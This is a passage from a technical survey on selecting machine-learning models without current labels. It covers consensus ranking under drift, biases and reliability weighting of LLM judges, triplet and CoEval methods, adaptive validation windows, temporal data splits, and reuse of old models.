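Between the second and third levels of blur, LaF's ranking went from nearly perfect to no better than random. The models' accuracies still differed by more than 30 points at the third level, and a small labelled sample was enough to rank them well. At the fifth level, the worst model was right on only 2% of the images, below the 10% expected from random guessing, so blur was pushing it towards particular wrong digits. If blur pushes many models towards the same wrong digits, s rises while c falls, and a better model no longer matches the consensus more often than a worse one.

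Low accuracy in some models isn't enough to cause this. Under the heaviest artificial frost, the worst model was right on 9% of the images, but the best was right on 95%, and LaF's correlation was 0.99. The unlabelled data don't directly show which of these situations a pool is in, because models that fail together can still agree.

Concept drift can also make the consensus rank the best model last. Suppose an accounting firm has ten classifiers for deductible expenses, nine trained before a change in the tax law and one trained after it. Each is always right under the law it learned, and the change alters the correct label for 5% of receipts. The newest classifier now has an accuracy of 1.00 and the others have 0.95. The majority vote always matches the nine older classifiers, so measured against it they score 1.00 and the newest scores 0.95. Choosing by consensus therefore gives a regret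 of 0.05. Repeating the vote on each month's receipts doesn't help until classifiers trained under the new law outnumber the old ones.

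## Ranking language models without reference answers

Consensus labels need answers that can match exactly, such as "cat" or "dog". Language models mostly answer in free text, and two good summaries of the same article may not share a single sentence. Without a majority answer to use as a label, a judge has to decide which of two texts is better. If no people are available, the judge is usually another language model, and sometimes the candidates have to judge one another.

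Usually, a judge model compares two candidate models' answers to the same question and picks the better one. Repeating this over many questions and pairs of models gives each candidate a win rate, which determines its rank. Some judges give each answer a score instead.

### What sways a judge

The best-known bias is position bias, a preference for whichever answer comes first or second. It has shrunk a great deal, but some judges still have a strong bias. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) swapped the two answers and counted the changed verdicts, leaving out changes that also occur when the same prompt is sent again. Five judges from 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100, while two judges from 2024 changed 37 and 21. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that their preference for one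 position ranged from 0.2 to 19.2 percentage points from an even split. Two judges with a large bias, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, gave nearly identical verdicts when asked again, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is fair. Asking in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias.

Studies disagree on whether judges favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and the verdict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that most of its five judges favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. When Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer, all five of their 2026 judges marked it down. Emotional language and invented citations also changed verdicts. On maths and science questions where one answer was clearer than the other, padding and emotional language lowered these five judges' accuracy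 from 94–98% to 77–84%.

Judges also tend to give higher scores to candidates from their own model family. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) measured a bonus of 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, which is enough to decide a close contest.

Choosing a judge is itself a model selection problem. Norman and colleagues ranked Llama 3.3 70B fifth of 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the top judge was the same under all three prompts in only 4 of 35 combinations of language and criterion.

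### Triplets: finding the worst of three

*Ranking Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Dhurandhar, Nair and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to avoid choosing a judge. The method takes three models at a time and has each one judge the other two. The judge doesn't need to give an opinion, because the method can compare the judge's answer with the other two and count the more similar one as better. If two models both rank the third lower, the method treats it as the worst of the three.

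The greedy version of the method builds a ranking as follows:

1. Start with any three models and remove the worst.
2. Add the next model, remove the worst of the new three, and continue until every model has had a turn. The two that remain are the top two.
3. Pick one of these two at random as the best.
4. Repeat the process on the removed models, using the best model as the judge to order each new pair.

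The full version compares every possible triplet. It gives each model a reputation based on how often it wins, gives more weight to the judgments of models with better reputations, and repeats until the reputations settle. The number of comparisons grows with the cube of the number of models instead of the square.

Dhurandhar and colleagues prove a condition under which the worst model always loses. Suppose three models have accuracies of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, and no two ever give the same wrong answer. The first two are wrong on at most 10% + 20% of questions between them, so they are both right, and agree, on at least 70%. The third can agree with either of them only where it is right, which is at most 60% of the time. Both therefore rank it last. In general, with accuracies aᵢ > aⱼ > aₖ and two models sharing wrong answers on at most a fraction m of questions, the condition is

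aₖ < aᵢ + aⱼ − 1 − m

Rearranging gives aⱼ − aₖ > (1 − aᵢ) + m. The worst model must trail the middle one by more than the best model's error rate plus the rate of shared mistakes. If the best model is 90% accurate, that gap has to be over ten points. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can also work with smaller gaps, but the proof offers no assurance for close candidates. Even when the condition holds for every triplet, the greedy method chooses between the top two by coin toss. (Dhurandhar and colleagues mention that the last comparison could settle it instead.)

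In one test, the greedy and full versions of the method ranked ten models on news summaries. Both scored 0.84 on rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for a perfect match and gives more weight to the top of the list. Prometheus-2, a model trained as a judge, scored 0.81, but by the standard formula even a random order of ten models would score about 0.80. On a separate measure of the top three places, the greedy version scored 0.30 and the full version 0.20, compared with about 0.21 for a random order. Both versions did better with more articles. They also correctly picked the best of four versions of a chat model, as judged by three people, and swapped only the middle two.

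Like the consensus methods, the triplet methods did poorly on simulated questions with very few possible answers, where wrong answers often match. When the candidates were close in quality, the triplet methods did about as well as comparing each model's answers with the most common answer.

### Giving each judge a reliability

Triplets produce an order but no measure of how certain it is. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking from paired comparisons, gives each candidate i a score sᵢ and makes its chance of beating j depend on the difference sᵢ − sⱼ. In its basic form it treats all judges alike. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add a reliability γₖ for each judge k:

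P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γₖ(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

A judge with a large γ nearly always picks the candidate with the higher score, and one with a γ near 0 picks almost at random. The method finds the scores and reliabilities that best fit all the verdicts together.

The verdicts can't determine every number in the formula. Adding 5 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and doubling every score while halving every γ leaves the products unchanged. Xu and colleagues therefore make the scores add up to 0 and the reliabilities multiply to 1, which doesn't affect the ranking. Reversing every sign would also fit the verdicts equally well, as with the agreement rates earlier, so γ has to be positive, which assumes that every judge leans towards the better candidate. Xu and colleagues point out that γ measures how sharply a judge follows the ranking that the model has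 learned, not whether the judge is objectively right.

An unreliable judge can reverse the ranking of two candidates. Suppose the true scores are 2 for B, 1 for A and 0 for C. One judge has a γ of 1, and the other, unreliable judge has a γ of 0.25. Both compare A with C equally often, but only the unreliable judge compares B with C, and neither compares A with B.

| | Reliable judge | Unreliable judge | All verdicts together |
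|---|---|---|---|
| A beats C | 73% | 56% | 65% |
| B beats C | – | 62% | 62% |

An unweighted ranking puts A first, because A beats C more often overall. But the unreliable judge compared both A and B with C, and preferred B more often. The model can estimate this judge's reliability from the comparisons of A with C. A's win rate is 73% with the first judge and 56% with the unreliable one. These rates correspond to log-odds of 1 and 0.25, so the unreliable judge is a quarter as sensitive as the first. B's win rate of 62% corresponds to log-odds of 0.5. Dividing by 0.25 gives B a lead over C of 2, compared with 1 for A, so B ranks first again.

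Collecting more verdicts of the same kind makes the mistake in the unweighted ranking look more certain. A's lead of 2.4 points in win rate is about one standard error with 1,000 comparisons of each pair, and about three and a half with 10,000. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, the unweighted model's 95% intervals contained the true scores less often as the data grew, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong values. Even when the scores are wrong, the unweighted order is right in the long run if every judge compares every pair equally often and leans towards the better candidate.

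Xu and colleagues tested the method on a mixed pool of six weaker and two stronger judges. Weighting raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92, but the reference came from their own weighted model fitted to more data, which favours the weighted method. A fairer test used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on chatbots. The correlation rose from 0.970 to 0.996, and GPT-4 moved from third place to first. GPT-4 scored 0.728 and the runner-up 0.725, each with a margin of about ±0.21, so the method did not clearly separate the two.

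### CoEval: weighting the questions too

*CoEval* (Apartsin and Aperstein, 2026) is designed for cases where someone has neither labels nor suitable questions. A "teacher" model writes new questions and a scoring guide from a short description of the task. The candidate models answer the questions, and a panel of judges from different companies scores the answers.

CoEval then computes two sets of weights. A judge's weight depends on how well its scores agree with those of the rest of the panel. A question's weight is the variance of the candidates' scores on it, so a question that everyone answers equally well counts for nothing. If judge j gives candidate m a score of sₘᵢⱼ on question i, the candidate's total, apart from a scaling factor, is

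Σᵢ dᵢ Σⱼ wⱼ sₘᵢⱼ

where dᵢ is the question's weight and wⱼ is the judge's. A high variance can also mean that a question brings out a bias in the judges, and CoEval gives such a question a high weight too.

Apartsin and Aperstein ranked thirteen models, from GPT-4o down to the very small Llama 3.2 1B, on science questions with known answers. The table shows the rank correlation with the true order.

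| Method | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.88 |
| Judge weights only | 0.92 |
| Question weights only | 0.94 |
| Both weights | 0.95 |
| Plain average, with a random judge added | 0.85 |
| Both weights, with a random judge added | 0.95 |

The random judge got a weight of zero. Most of the improvement came from the question weights, which don't depend on knowing which judges are good.

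This test is easier than the situation CoEval is meant for, because science questions have definite answers. In a related test on such questions, three leading judges agreed with one another on every item. On summaries, the panel's scores had a correlation of only 0.23 with an automatic measure of similarity to a reference summary. That measure is a rough guide to quality, so the low correlation doesn't prove that the panel was wrong, but the free-text case remains largely untested.

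### A good ranking can still give a poor choice

The correlations that CoEval reports for this result across thirteen models, 0.95 (Spearman) and 0.87 (Kendall), are weak evidence that the top-ranked model is the best one. The same two values could occur with the best model ranked fourth, or with the top five in the correct order and some swaps further down. Apartsin and Aperstein don't report the regret of choosing the top-ranked model. As with source accuracy, the wide range of models also makes a high correlation easier to reach.

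Two of their other experiments show how unstable a close ranking can be. On 40 generated questions about clinical reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.873 and GPT-4o mini scored 0.864. On another 25 clinical questions, with judges from the same three companies, GPT-4o mini came first of six models and GPT-3.5 Turbo came last. The margins of error overlapped in the first experiment, so it gave no good reason to prefer either model, but anyone who went by the top score would have chosen the one that came last in the second.

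The most direct evidence comes from Bodhwani and colleagues at Amazon. They tested 25 customer-service agents, built from 14 language models, in conversations with simulated customers. A judge scored the conversations, and mostly automatic checks recorded whether each agent had completed the task. The judge's ranking correlated at 0.94 with the ranking by task success. When two agents' success rates were far apart, the judge ranked the worse one higher less than 1% of the time. When the rates differed by less than 0.1, it did so 31% of the time (95% interval 12% to 50%). Other judges had error rates of 30% to 39% on these close pairs, which made up 55% of all pairs in the top half of the ranking.

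A coin toss would be wrong 50% of the time, so the judge probably still helped a little. A wrong choice between two close agents lowers the success rate by less than 0.1, and some of the 31% may come from noise in the measured success rates. These results are encouraging for someone who only wants to avoid a bad model, but much less so for someone who has already narrowed the pool to a few good ones.

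### When the candidates are stronger than the judges

New models are often better than any available judge. If a judge can't solve a problem, it may reject a correct solution or prefer the more convincing of two wrong ones. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) compared a strong judge, Claude Opus, with a much smaller one, Qwen3-14B, on six systems that answered questions about solar-cell materials. Six systems form 15 pairs, so each value of Kendall's tau corresponds to a number of pairs ranked in the wrong order.

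| What the judge received | Claude Opus | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | 0 of 15 | 2 of 15 |
| Retrieved passages | 1 of 15 | 5 of 15 |
| Question and answer only | 2 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

Without any help, the smaller judge's ranking was close to random.

The best evidence that older models can help assess newer ones comes from *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026). To predict how well 16 new models would do on harder problems, judges compared the models' worked solutions to easy problems with those of models from the preceding half-year whose ability was already known. The judges saw only correct solutions. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the older ones had 5.3 times the squared error of these predictions.

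The method was less dependable in earlier periods. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, which solved problems in a new way. In maths and science, the judges failed in four of ten periods to beat a baseline that gives every new model the same score. The method also needs older models with known ability, so it isn't fully label-free.

### When the judges share mistakes

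Weights based on agreement handle independent errors well. When Apartsin and Aperstein added six random judges to a panel of four, the weighted scores were as accurate as before, because random judges don't agree with anyone. Opposite biases can also cancel. One of their judges penalised length (a correlation of −0.18 between length and score) and another rewarded it (+0.23), but the panel's average score had a correlation of 0.01 with length.

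When five bad judges with the same systematic error joined four good ones, the five became the consensus, received all the weight and reversed the ranking. Xu and colleagues assume that judges' errors are independent once the scores and reliabilities are known, so their method is also vulnerable to shared errors.

Real judges do share errors. In *PRIMEAPE*, the five best judges agreed with one another more than with people, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.46 compared with 0.28. Lukassen and colleagues found that misleading cues tended to change different judges' verdicts on the same prompts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how much a panel loses in this way. Nine judges from seven model families decided whether one sentence follows from another, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula for the number of independent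 votes then gives

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

On three datasets, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0%, 77.7% and 88.7% of the time, compared with 71.8%, 84.2% and 91.2% for the best single judge, which could be identified only with labels. Weighting the votes by accuracy or with the Dawid–Skene model closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when Kohli gave the methods the correct answers.

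Using judges from several companies still makes sense because it reduces the effect of family favouritism, but it didn't make Kohli's judges independent. Giving each judge better evidence may help more than adding judges. In the solar-cell study, retrieved passages reduced the number of pairs that both judges ordered wrongly. Bodhwani and colleagues compared two judges. The first saw only the conversation and rated customer satisfaction, while the second also saw the task and the agent's actions in the shop's systems. Of the conversations that the first judge rated as satisfactory, 33% had failed, not far below the overall failure rate of 40%. For the second judge, the figure was 20%.

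## Using labelled data from earlier periods

Labels for a new period often arrive late. A company that predicts disk errors a week ahead finds out after a week whether it was right, while a bank that predicts loan defaults may have to wait a year. When either has to choose a model for the current period, it already has labels from earlier periods. Unlike confidence scores, consensus labels or judges' verdicts, these labels show directly which model was right, though the best model may have changed since then.

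The newest labels come from conditions most like today's, but there may be only a few dozen, so a comparison of models based only on them is noisy. Going back several years might give thousands of labels and much less noise, but some may date from before a change that reversed the models' ranking.

### How far back to look

Han and colleagues treat this as the problem of choosing a window. They divide time into periods, such as months, each with some labelled examples. They estimate a model's current loss by averaging its loss over all the examples in the last k periods. This average can be wrong in two ways.

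The loss may have been different in some of the older periods. If μⱼ is the model's true average loss in period j, and t is the current period, the resulting error is at most

bias(k) = the largest |μⱼ − μₜ| among the last k periods

This can only grow as the window gets longer. The other error comes from having a finite sample. If the window contains B examples, their losses have an average variance of σ² and M is the width of the range of possible losses, then with probability at least 1 − δ this error is at most

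noise(k) = σ√(2 ln(2/δ)/B) + 2M ln(2/δ)/(3B)

The first part is ordinary sampling error, and the second allows for rare, large losses in small samples. The noise usually shrinks as the window gets longer, so the best window has the smallest sum of bias and noise. Suppose that each period has one example and the loss changes by at most Δ from one period to the next. The best window length is then proportional to Δ^(−2/3) and the error to Δ^(1/3). If the drift is eight times slower, the best window is four times longer and the error is half as large.

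In practice nobody knows the true losses or variances, so Han and colleagues replace both terms with quantities that they can compute. For the noise, they use the variance in the sample and make the second part more than four times as large. For the bias, they compare each window with every shorter one. If the averages over 12 months and 3 months differ by more than the noise in both can explain, the rest of the difference must come from a real change:

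estimated bias(k) = the largest value of |average(k) − average(i)| − noise(k) − noise(i) over all i ≤ k, or 0 if that is negative

They then choose the window with the smallest sum of estimated bias and estimated noise.

Han and colleagues prove an oracle inequality for this procedure, which compares it with what someone with perfect knowledge could achieve. With high probability, the error of the chosen window is at most three times the smallest possible sum of true bias and estimated noise. If a sudden change happened K periods ago, then without needing the date of the change, the procedure is about as accurate as using the last K periods, apart from a logarithmic factor.

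### A change three months ago

Han and colleagues choose between two models by applying the same procedure to the difference between the models' losses. In the earlier example, two yes-or-no classifiers, A and B, disagree on a tenth of all inputs. Suppose that for nine months A is right on 70% of the disputed inputs, so it leads by 0.04 in accuracy. Then the rules for the correct answer change, and for the last three months A is right on only 30% of those inputs and trails by 0.04. Each month has 1,000 labelled inputs.

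The table shows what the procedure computes if every month's sample matches the true averages. It uses the settings from Han and colleagues' experiments, δ = 0.1 and M = 0, which remove the second part of the noise term.

| Window | A's average lead | Noise | Estimated bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | −0.040 | 0.024 | 0 | 0.024 |
| 3 months | −0.040 | 0.014 | 0 | 0.014 |
| 4 months | −0.020 | 0.012 | 0 | 0.012 |
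| 6 months | 0 | 0.010 | 0.016 | 0.026 |
| 12 months | +0.020 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.046 |

The four-month window has the smallest sum, so the procedure correctly chooses B. If it had averaged over all 12 months, it would have chosen A, with a regret of 0.04. The chosen window includes one month from before the change, because adding that month moved the average by only 0.020, which is less than the combined noise of the two windows (0.026). Including it halves B's estimated lead but doesn't change the choice.

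The oracle inequality is weaker than this result suggests. Its bound is three times the best sum, or 0.042, and the wrong choice would be worse by only 0.04, so the inequality alone doesn't rule out that choice, even with 3,000 labels since the change.

With 100 labels a month instead of 1,000, the procedure fails. The three-month and twelve-month averages still differ by 0.060, but their combined noise is now 0.067, so the estimated bias is zero for every window. The procedure then uses all 12 months and chooses A. Someone who knew when the rules changed and used only the 300 labels since then would choose B about 99% of the time. Knowing the date of a new law or a software update can therefore help more than choosing the window automatically.

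### From two models to many

Comparing models by the difference in their losses also lets the procedure use older data. A fall in accuracy shared by all the candidates cancels in the comparison, so labels from before the fall are still useful for choosing a model, though not for estimating any one model's accuracy. *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction* (Capponi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, adds that each pair of models can have its own window of past data.

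For larger pools, Han and colleagues use a knockout tournament. They pair up the models, compare each pair, and send the winners to the next round until one is left. Ten models need nine comparisons over four rounds, while comparing every pair would take 45. But the best model can lose in any round, so the guarantee weakens as the number of rounds grows.

Capponi and colleagues use a different tournament with a sharper guarantee. They draw one model at random and compare it with every other remaining model. Only the models that beat it stay in, and if none does, the drawn model wins. The average number of comparisons is still proportional to the number of models.

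Because different pairs of models can be compared over different windows, the results can be circular. Model A might beat B over the past year, B beat C over the past month, and C beat A over the past quarter. The winner of a knockout tournament then depends on which models are paired first.

### How the adaptive window performed

Han and colleagues compared their procedure with fixed windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256 periods on four datasets. Two were simulations in which the models estimated an average that either stayed constant or kept changing. The third tracked the share of machine-learning preprints that were about deep learning over 200 weeks, with only five labelled preprints a week for validation. For these three datasets, the candidate models were averages over different lengths of history. The fourth contained 211,432 apartment sales in Dubai over 192 months, and the candidates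 were ten price models, one for each combination of two learning methods and five lengths of training history.

The table shows squared errors, so lower is better. For house prices it gives the whole error in predicting the logarithm of the price. For the other datasets it gives only the part above the lowest possible error.

| Data | Adaptive | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
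| Simulation, constant | 0.015 | 0.043 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Simulation, changing | 0.139 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.539 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| Preprint topics (× 1,000) | 2.4 | 6.7 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| House prices | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.069 | 0.071 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

The adaptive window beat every fixed window on the changing simulation. On the other three datasets the best fixed window did better, but nobody could have known in advance which one was best. A fixed window of 16 periods did at least as well as the adaptive window on those three, but had almost four times the adaptive window's error on the changing simulation. The adaptive window is therefore useful mainly because it protects against a bad choice of fixed window.

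The column for a window of 1 shows the results of using only the current period's labels. In Dubai those labels were enough, because an average month had about 220 sales for validation. With only five labels a week, adding older preprints reduced the excess error from 6.7 to 2.4. Old labels help most when current ones are scarce, but the toy case shows that this is also when a recent change is hardest to detect.

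### When the newest labels are missing

Han and colleagues assume at least one labelled example in every period, including the current one. Without labels from the current period, their procedure can't detect a change that has just happened. Suppose labels in the toy case take three months to arrive. Every available label then dates from before the change, so A leads by 0.04 in every window and the estimated bias is zero. The procedure chooses A, and neither the bias estimate nor the noise term of only 0.008 indicates a problem.

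Capponi and colleagues adapt the method to labels that stop at the previous period. Their guarantee therefore includes an extra error term that depends on how much the data have changed between the labelled periods in the window and the present. This term remains even with the shortest window if the change happened after the last label. They also prove that, in the worst case, any method of training a model on old data has an error that grows in proportion to the difference between the old and current distributions.

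They tested the method on the daily returns of 17 portfolios of US shares, one for each industry, from January 1990 to November 2016. Each month, the method used labels up to the month before to choose among linear models and random forests with different settings and lengths of training history. There was good reason to expect the best model to change, because during each of three recessions, a linear model trained on the last 64 months beat a random forest trained on all earlier data in more than half of the industries.

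The table gives R², the fraction by which a method's squared error is lower than that of always predicting a return of zero. A negative R² means the method did worse than predicting zero.

| Validation data | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive window | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
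| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All earlier months | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |

The best fixed window was different in each of the three recessions, and in two of them it was not the shortest. Capponi and colleagues suggest that a longer window can make the comparison more stable because data from a crisis are so volatile. A longer window may also include an earlier crisis that resembles the current one more than the preceding months do.

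The improvement over using all earlier months is small, since raising R² from 0.043 to 0.049 lowers the squared error by only about 0.6%. The improvement for 1990 is larger, from −0.031 to 0.009, but covers only five months. The data began in September 1987, so the 32-month window left out only the first one to five months. Those months included the stock market crash of October 1987, which may explain much of the 1990 improvement.

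### Where to cut the validation set

So far the candidate models already existed, and the only decision was which labels to compare them on. Someone who is also training the candidates has to divide the labelled history between training and validation. The usual advice is to keep the latest part for validation, because predicting it from earlier data resembles actual use. Two studies of tabular data (data in rows and columns) seem to disagree about this advice.

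In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) collected eight industry datasets for tasks such as predicting loan defaults, house prices and delivery times. They also examined 100 datasets from earlier benchmarks and found 53 that had probably changed over time, only 15 of which came with dates. Researchers had mostly split such datasets at random, so the training and test examples came from the same period.

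Rubachev and colleagues tested whether this matters by running four methods on three random splits and three time-based splits of each dataset, with 15 random seeds per split. One was XGBoost, which builds a series of decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones. The others were a plain neural network, a version of it with a better encoding of numbers, and TabR, a network that looks up similar training examples.

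The ranking of the methods changed when time-based splits replaced random ones, and XGBoost's lead over the neural networks shrank on six of the eight datasets. Rubachev and colleagues suggest that XGBoost may benefit more from the information that random splits leak by putting examples from the same day in both the training and test sets. Scores generally varied more from run to run on the time-based splits, so part of the change in ranking may be noise.

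XGBoost remained one of the best methods. In a larger comparison with time-based tests, its average rank was 2.9, compared with 3.8 for the network with better encoding and 5.0 for the plain network. The methods that look up similar examples ranked below the plain network, although they had beaten strong tree-based methods on older benchmarks. TabR had an average rank of 6.0, and ModernNCA, a similar method, had 5.6.

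These results show that a ranking from a random test set can be a poor guide to the ranking on later data. But we can't tell from them which part of the earlier data to use for validation, because Rubachev and colleagues used the same kind of split for training, validation and testing.

Cai and Ye (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift*, studied that question on the same eight datasets. They kept the later test period fixed and changed only how they split the earlier data. Averaged over 11 methods, splitting that data at random gave results 2.17% better than keeping the latest part for validation. "Better" means a lower prediction error or, for yes-or-no tasks, a higher AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one.

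The two studies therefore don't contradict each other. Both test on later data, and they differ only in where the validation set comes from.

### Training lag and validation bias

Cai and Ye give two reasons why the time-based division did worse. One is training lag. If the latest months go into the validation set, the model can't learn from them, although they resemble the test period most. The other is validation bias. The validation months come right after the training months, but the test months are further away, so the model is chosen for how well it predicts the near future when it will have to predict a more distant one.

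They measured each effect with three neural methods. To isolate training lag, they kept the validation and test sets the same and moved the training data closer to the test period. This improved results by 1.62% on average. To isolate validation bias, they kept the training and test sets the same and changed the validation set, so that the gap between training and validation data was closer to the gap between training and test data. This improved results by 0.59%.

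Nearly all of the improvement from reducing the lag came from two of the eight datasets. Errors in predicting house prices fell by 5% to 14%, depending on the method, and AUC for predicting whether shoppers would redeem an offer rose by about 3%. On the other six datasets, the average improvement was below 0.1% for each method. The two datasets that improved most also had the most uneven sampling over time, so the overall average of 1.62% is a poor guide to what to expect on a typical dataset.

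Only the experiment on validation bias is directly relevant to someone choosing among finished models. Training lag affects how good the models are rather than the choice among them, and moving the validation set can't add recent data to a model that is already trained. The 0.59% comes from selection, because the training data were identical and the validation set only decided which version of the model to keep. This result suggests testing candidates on labels for which the gap from the training data is about as long as the gap between training data and deployment will be. No candidate should have trained on those labels, which is hard to ensure with a random sample of the past.

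Cai and Ye propose training on the latest data and validating on the oldest. This removes the lag and puts the validation set about as far from the training data as the test set is, but in the other direction. The method assumes that drift is roughly symmetrical, so that going back six months changes the data about as much as going forward six months. When they moved the validation set to the other side of the training data in a separate test, results got worse by 0.91%, so the assumption holds only partly. It would be a poor assumption after a permanent change in the rules, because validating on the oldest labels would favour models that follow the old rules.

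The proposed split did as well as the random one and improved on the usual time-based split by 2.18% on average. For the plain neural network the improvement was 3.50%, but more than half of that came from the loan default dataset, where its AUC rose from 0.473 to 0.551. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the network was nearly useless on that dataset with either split.

Cai and Ye also report that their split was more stable. It raised the standard deviation of the results by 17% on average, compared with 154% for the random split. However, the random split's figure covers 45 runs on three divisions of the data, while their split has only one division. The random split's figure therefore includes variation between divisions, which theirs doesn't, although anyone who uses a random split does face that variation.

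The choice of split also affected which method looked best. With random validation, TabM, which combines several neural networks, had the best average rank at 2.75. With the proposed split, the tree-based method CatBoost came first at 2.125 and TabM dropped to 4.0. The test period was the same in both cases.

### Reusing old models in cloud operations

Companies that retrain a model every week or month end up with a collection of old ones. They normally use the newest and ignore the rest, but an old model may suit the current period better if earlier conditions have returned. *Can We Recycle Our Old Models?* tested this on three public datasets from large computing centres:

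- Google's data cover 627,000 computing jobs over 28 days in 2011. The task was to predict from a job's first five minutes whether it would fail.
- Backblaze, a storage company, recorded the condition of its hard drives from 2015 to 2017. The task was to predict errors in the following week, and the researchers divided the data into 36 months.
- Alibaba's data cover 701,000 machine-learning jobs over eight weeks in 2020, again with job failure as the outcome.

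The researchers trained four kinds of model: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest and a neural network. They retrained each after every period, using a window half as long as the whole dataset, and repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds. In each new period, they used a selection rule to choose among all the models of one kind trained so far.

The simplest rule ranks the models by their AUC in the latest labelled period. This isn't a fair test of the newest model, which was trained on data from that period. A revised rule therefore selects the newest model whenever the second-newest ranks first, on the assumption that the newest would have done even better.

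Another rule finds the past period most similar to the current one and ranks the models by their results there. Unlike a rolling window, it can use data from last January without including the months in between. It measures similarity with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any point in either period to its nearest neighbour in the other. A single job with an extreme memory request can therefore make two otherwise identical days look very different. The comparison also uses only the inputs, so it can't detect concept drift. Models that trained on the matching period may score too well there, so the original version of the rule ranks them below the others. A revised version omits this adjustment.

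The researchers also tested two label-free rules, mean confidence and LaF, which scores the models against a consensus. They compared all six rules with the oracle choice and with always using the newest model. The table lists the kinds of model for which each rule's choice had a significantly higher AUC than the newest model.

| Selection rule | Google | Backblaze |
|---|---|---|
| Latest period | Neural network, logistic regression | Logistic regression |
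| Latest period, revised | Logistic regression | Decision tree, logistic regression |
| Most similar period | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |
| Most similar period, revised | Neural network, logistic regression | Neural network, logistic regression |
| Mean confidence | Neural network, logistic regression | None |
| LaF | None | None |

On Alibaba's data, neither the rules nor the oracle choice beat the newest model. There were never more than four models to choose from, and eight weeks may have been too short for much drift. The oracle choice also did not significantly beat the newest model for random forests on Google's data. A better choice was possible in the other seven of the twelve combinations of dataset and model, and at least one rule beat the newest model in five of those seven.

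This is a modest success. The six rules were each tested on twelve combinations, and they won 14 of the 72 comparisons. Nine of those wins were with logistic regression, which is one of the two simplest of the four kinds of model, along with the decision tree. None was with random forests. The significance tests treat the 100 random seeds as the sample, so they show that a result doesn't depend on chance in training, but not that it would hold for another month or another computing centre.

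Mean confidence may have worked on Google's data because the candidates were so alike. They were the same kind of model trained at different times, and two consecutive models shared 13 of their 14 days of training data. They may therefore have been overconfident by similar amounts, which wouldn't change their ranking. This similarity is a problem for LaF, which needs models that make different mistakes.

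The researchers also used Kendall's tau to compare each rule's full ranking with the true one. The revised similarity rule did best and was in the top statistical group in ten of the twelve combinations. Ignoring the overlap with training data seems to have helped it, although that overlap should make the scores less reliable. The researchers suspect that ignoring the overlap made the rule choose newer models more often. If so, part of its success came from favouring recent models rather than finding similar periods.

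A better ranking didn't always lead to a better choice. On Backblaze's data, the revised similarity rule was in the top group for all four kinds of model, but it beat the newest model for only two. With decision trees, only the revised latest-period rule beat the newest model.

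## How often the best model in validation stops being the best

Labels from earlier periods help in choosing a model only if the model that did best then is still the best, or close to it, in the deployment period. Several studies report how often that happens, but their rates are hard to compare, partly because picking the best of 50 candidates is harder than picking the better of two, even when nothing has changed. A finite test sample can also rank two models in the wrong order by chance, and few of the studies separate these errors from drift.

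### Swapping places with no drift at all

Suppose two yes-or-no classifiers differ by 0.01 in true accuracy and disagree on 10% of inputs. With 1,000 shared test inputs, as in the earlier example, the measured gap has a standard error of about √(0.1/1,000) = 0.01, as large as the true gap. The worse model therefore scores higher in about 16% of such samples.

Now suppose someone tests both models in two periods between which nothing has changed. The models swap places if the worse one leads in exactly one of the two periods:

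2 × 0.16 × 0.84 = 0.27

So about 27% of such pairs would switch rank even without drift. With 4,000 inputs per period, or with a true gap of 0.02, the rate drops to about 4%. Choosing on the first sample picks the worse model 16% of the time and loses 0.01 each time, so the expected regret is only 0.0016.

Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of models biases the winning score upward. Suppose ten models are equally good and each pair disagrees on 10% of the 1,000 inputs. The gap between any two scores has a standard error of 0.01, so the noise specific to each model has a standard deviation of 0.01/√2, or about 0.007. The rest of the noise comes from inputs that are easy or hard for every model, which move all the scores together. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score is on average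 about 0.011 too high.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's score too high by | Chance that it wins again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.004 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.008 | 20% |
| 10 | 0.011 | 10% |
| 20 | 0.013 | 5% |
| 50 | 0.016 | 2% |

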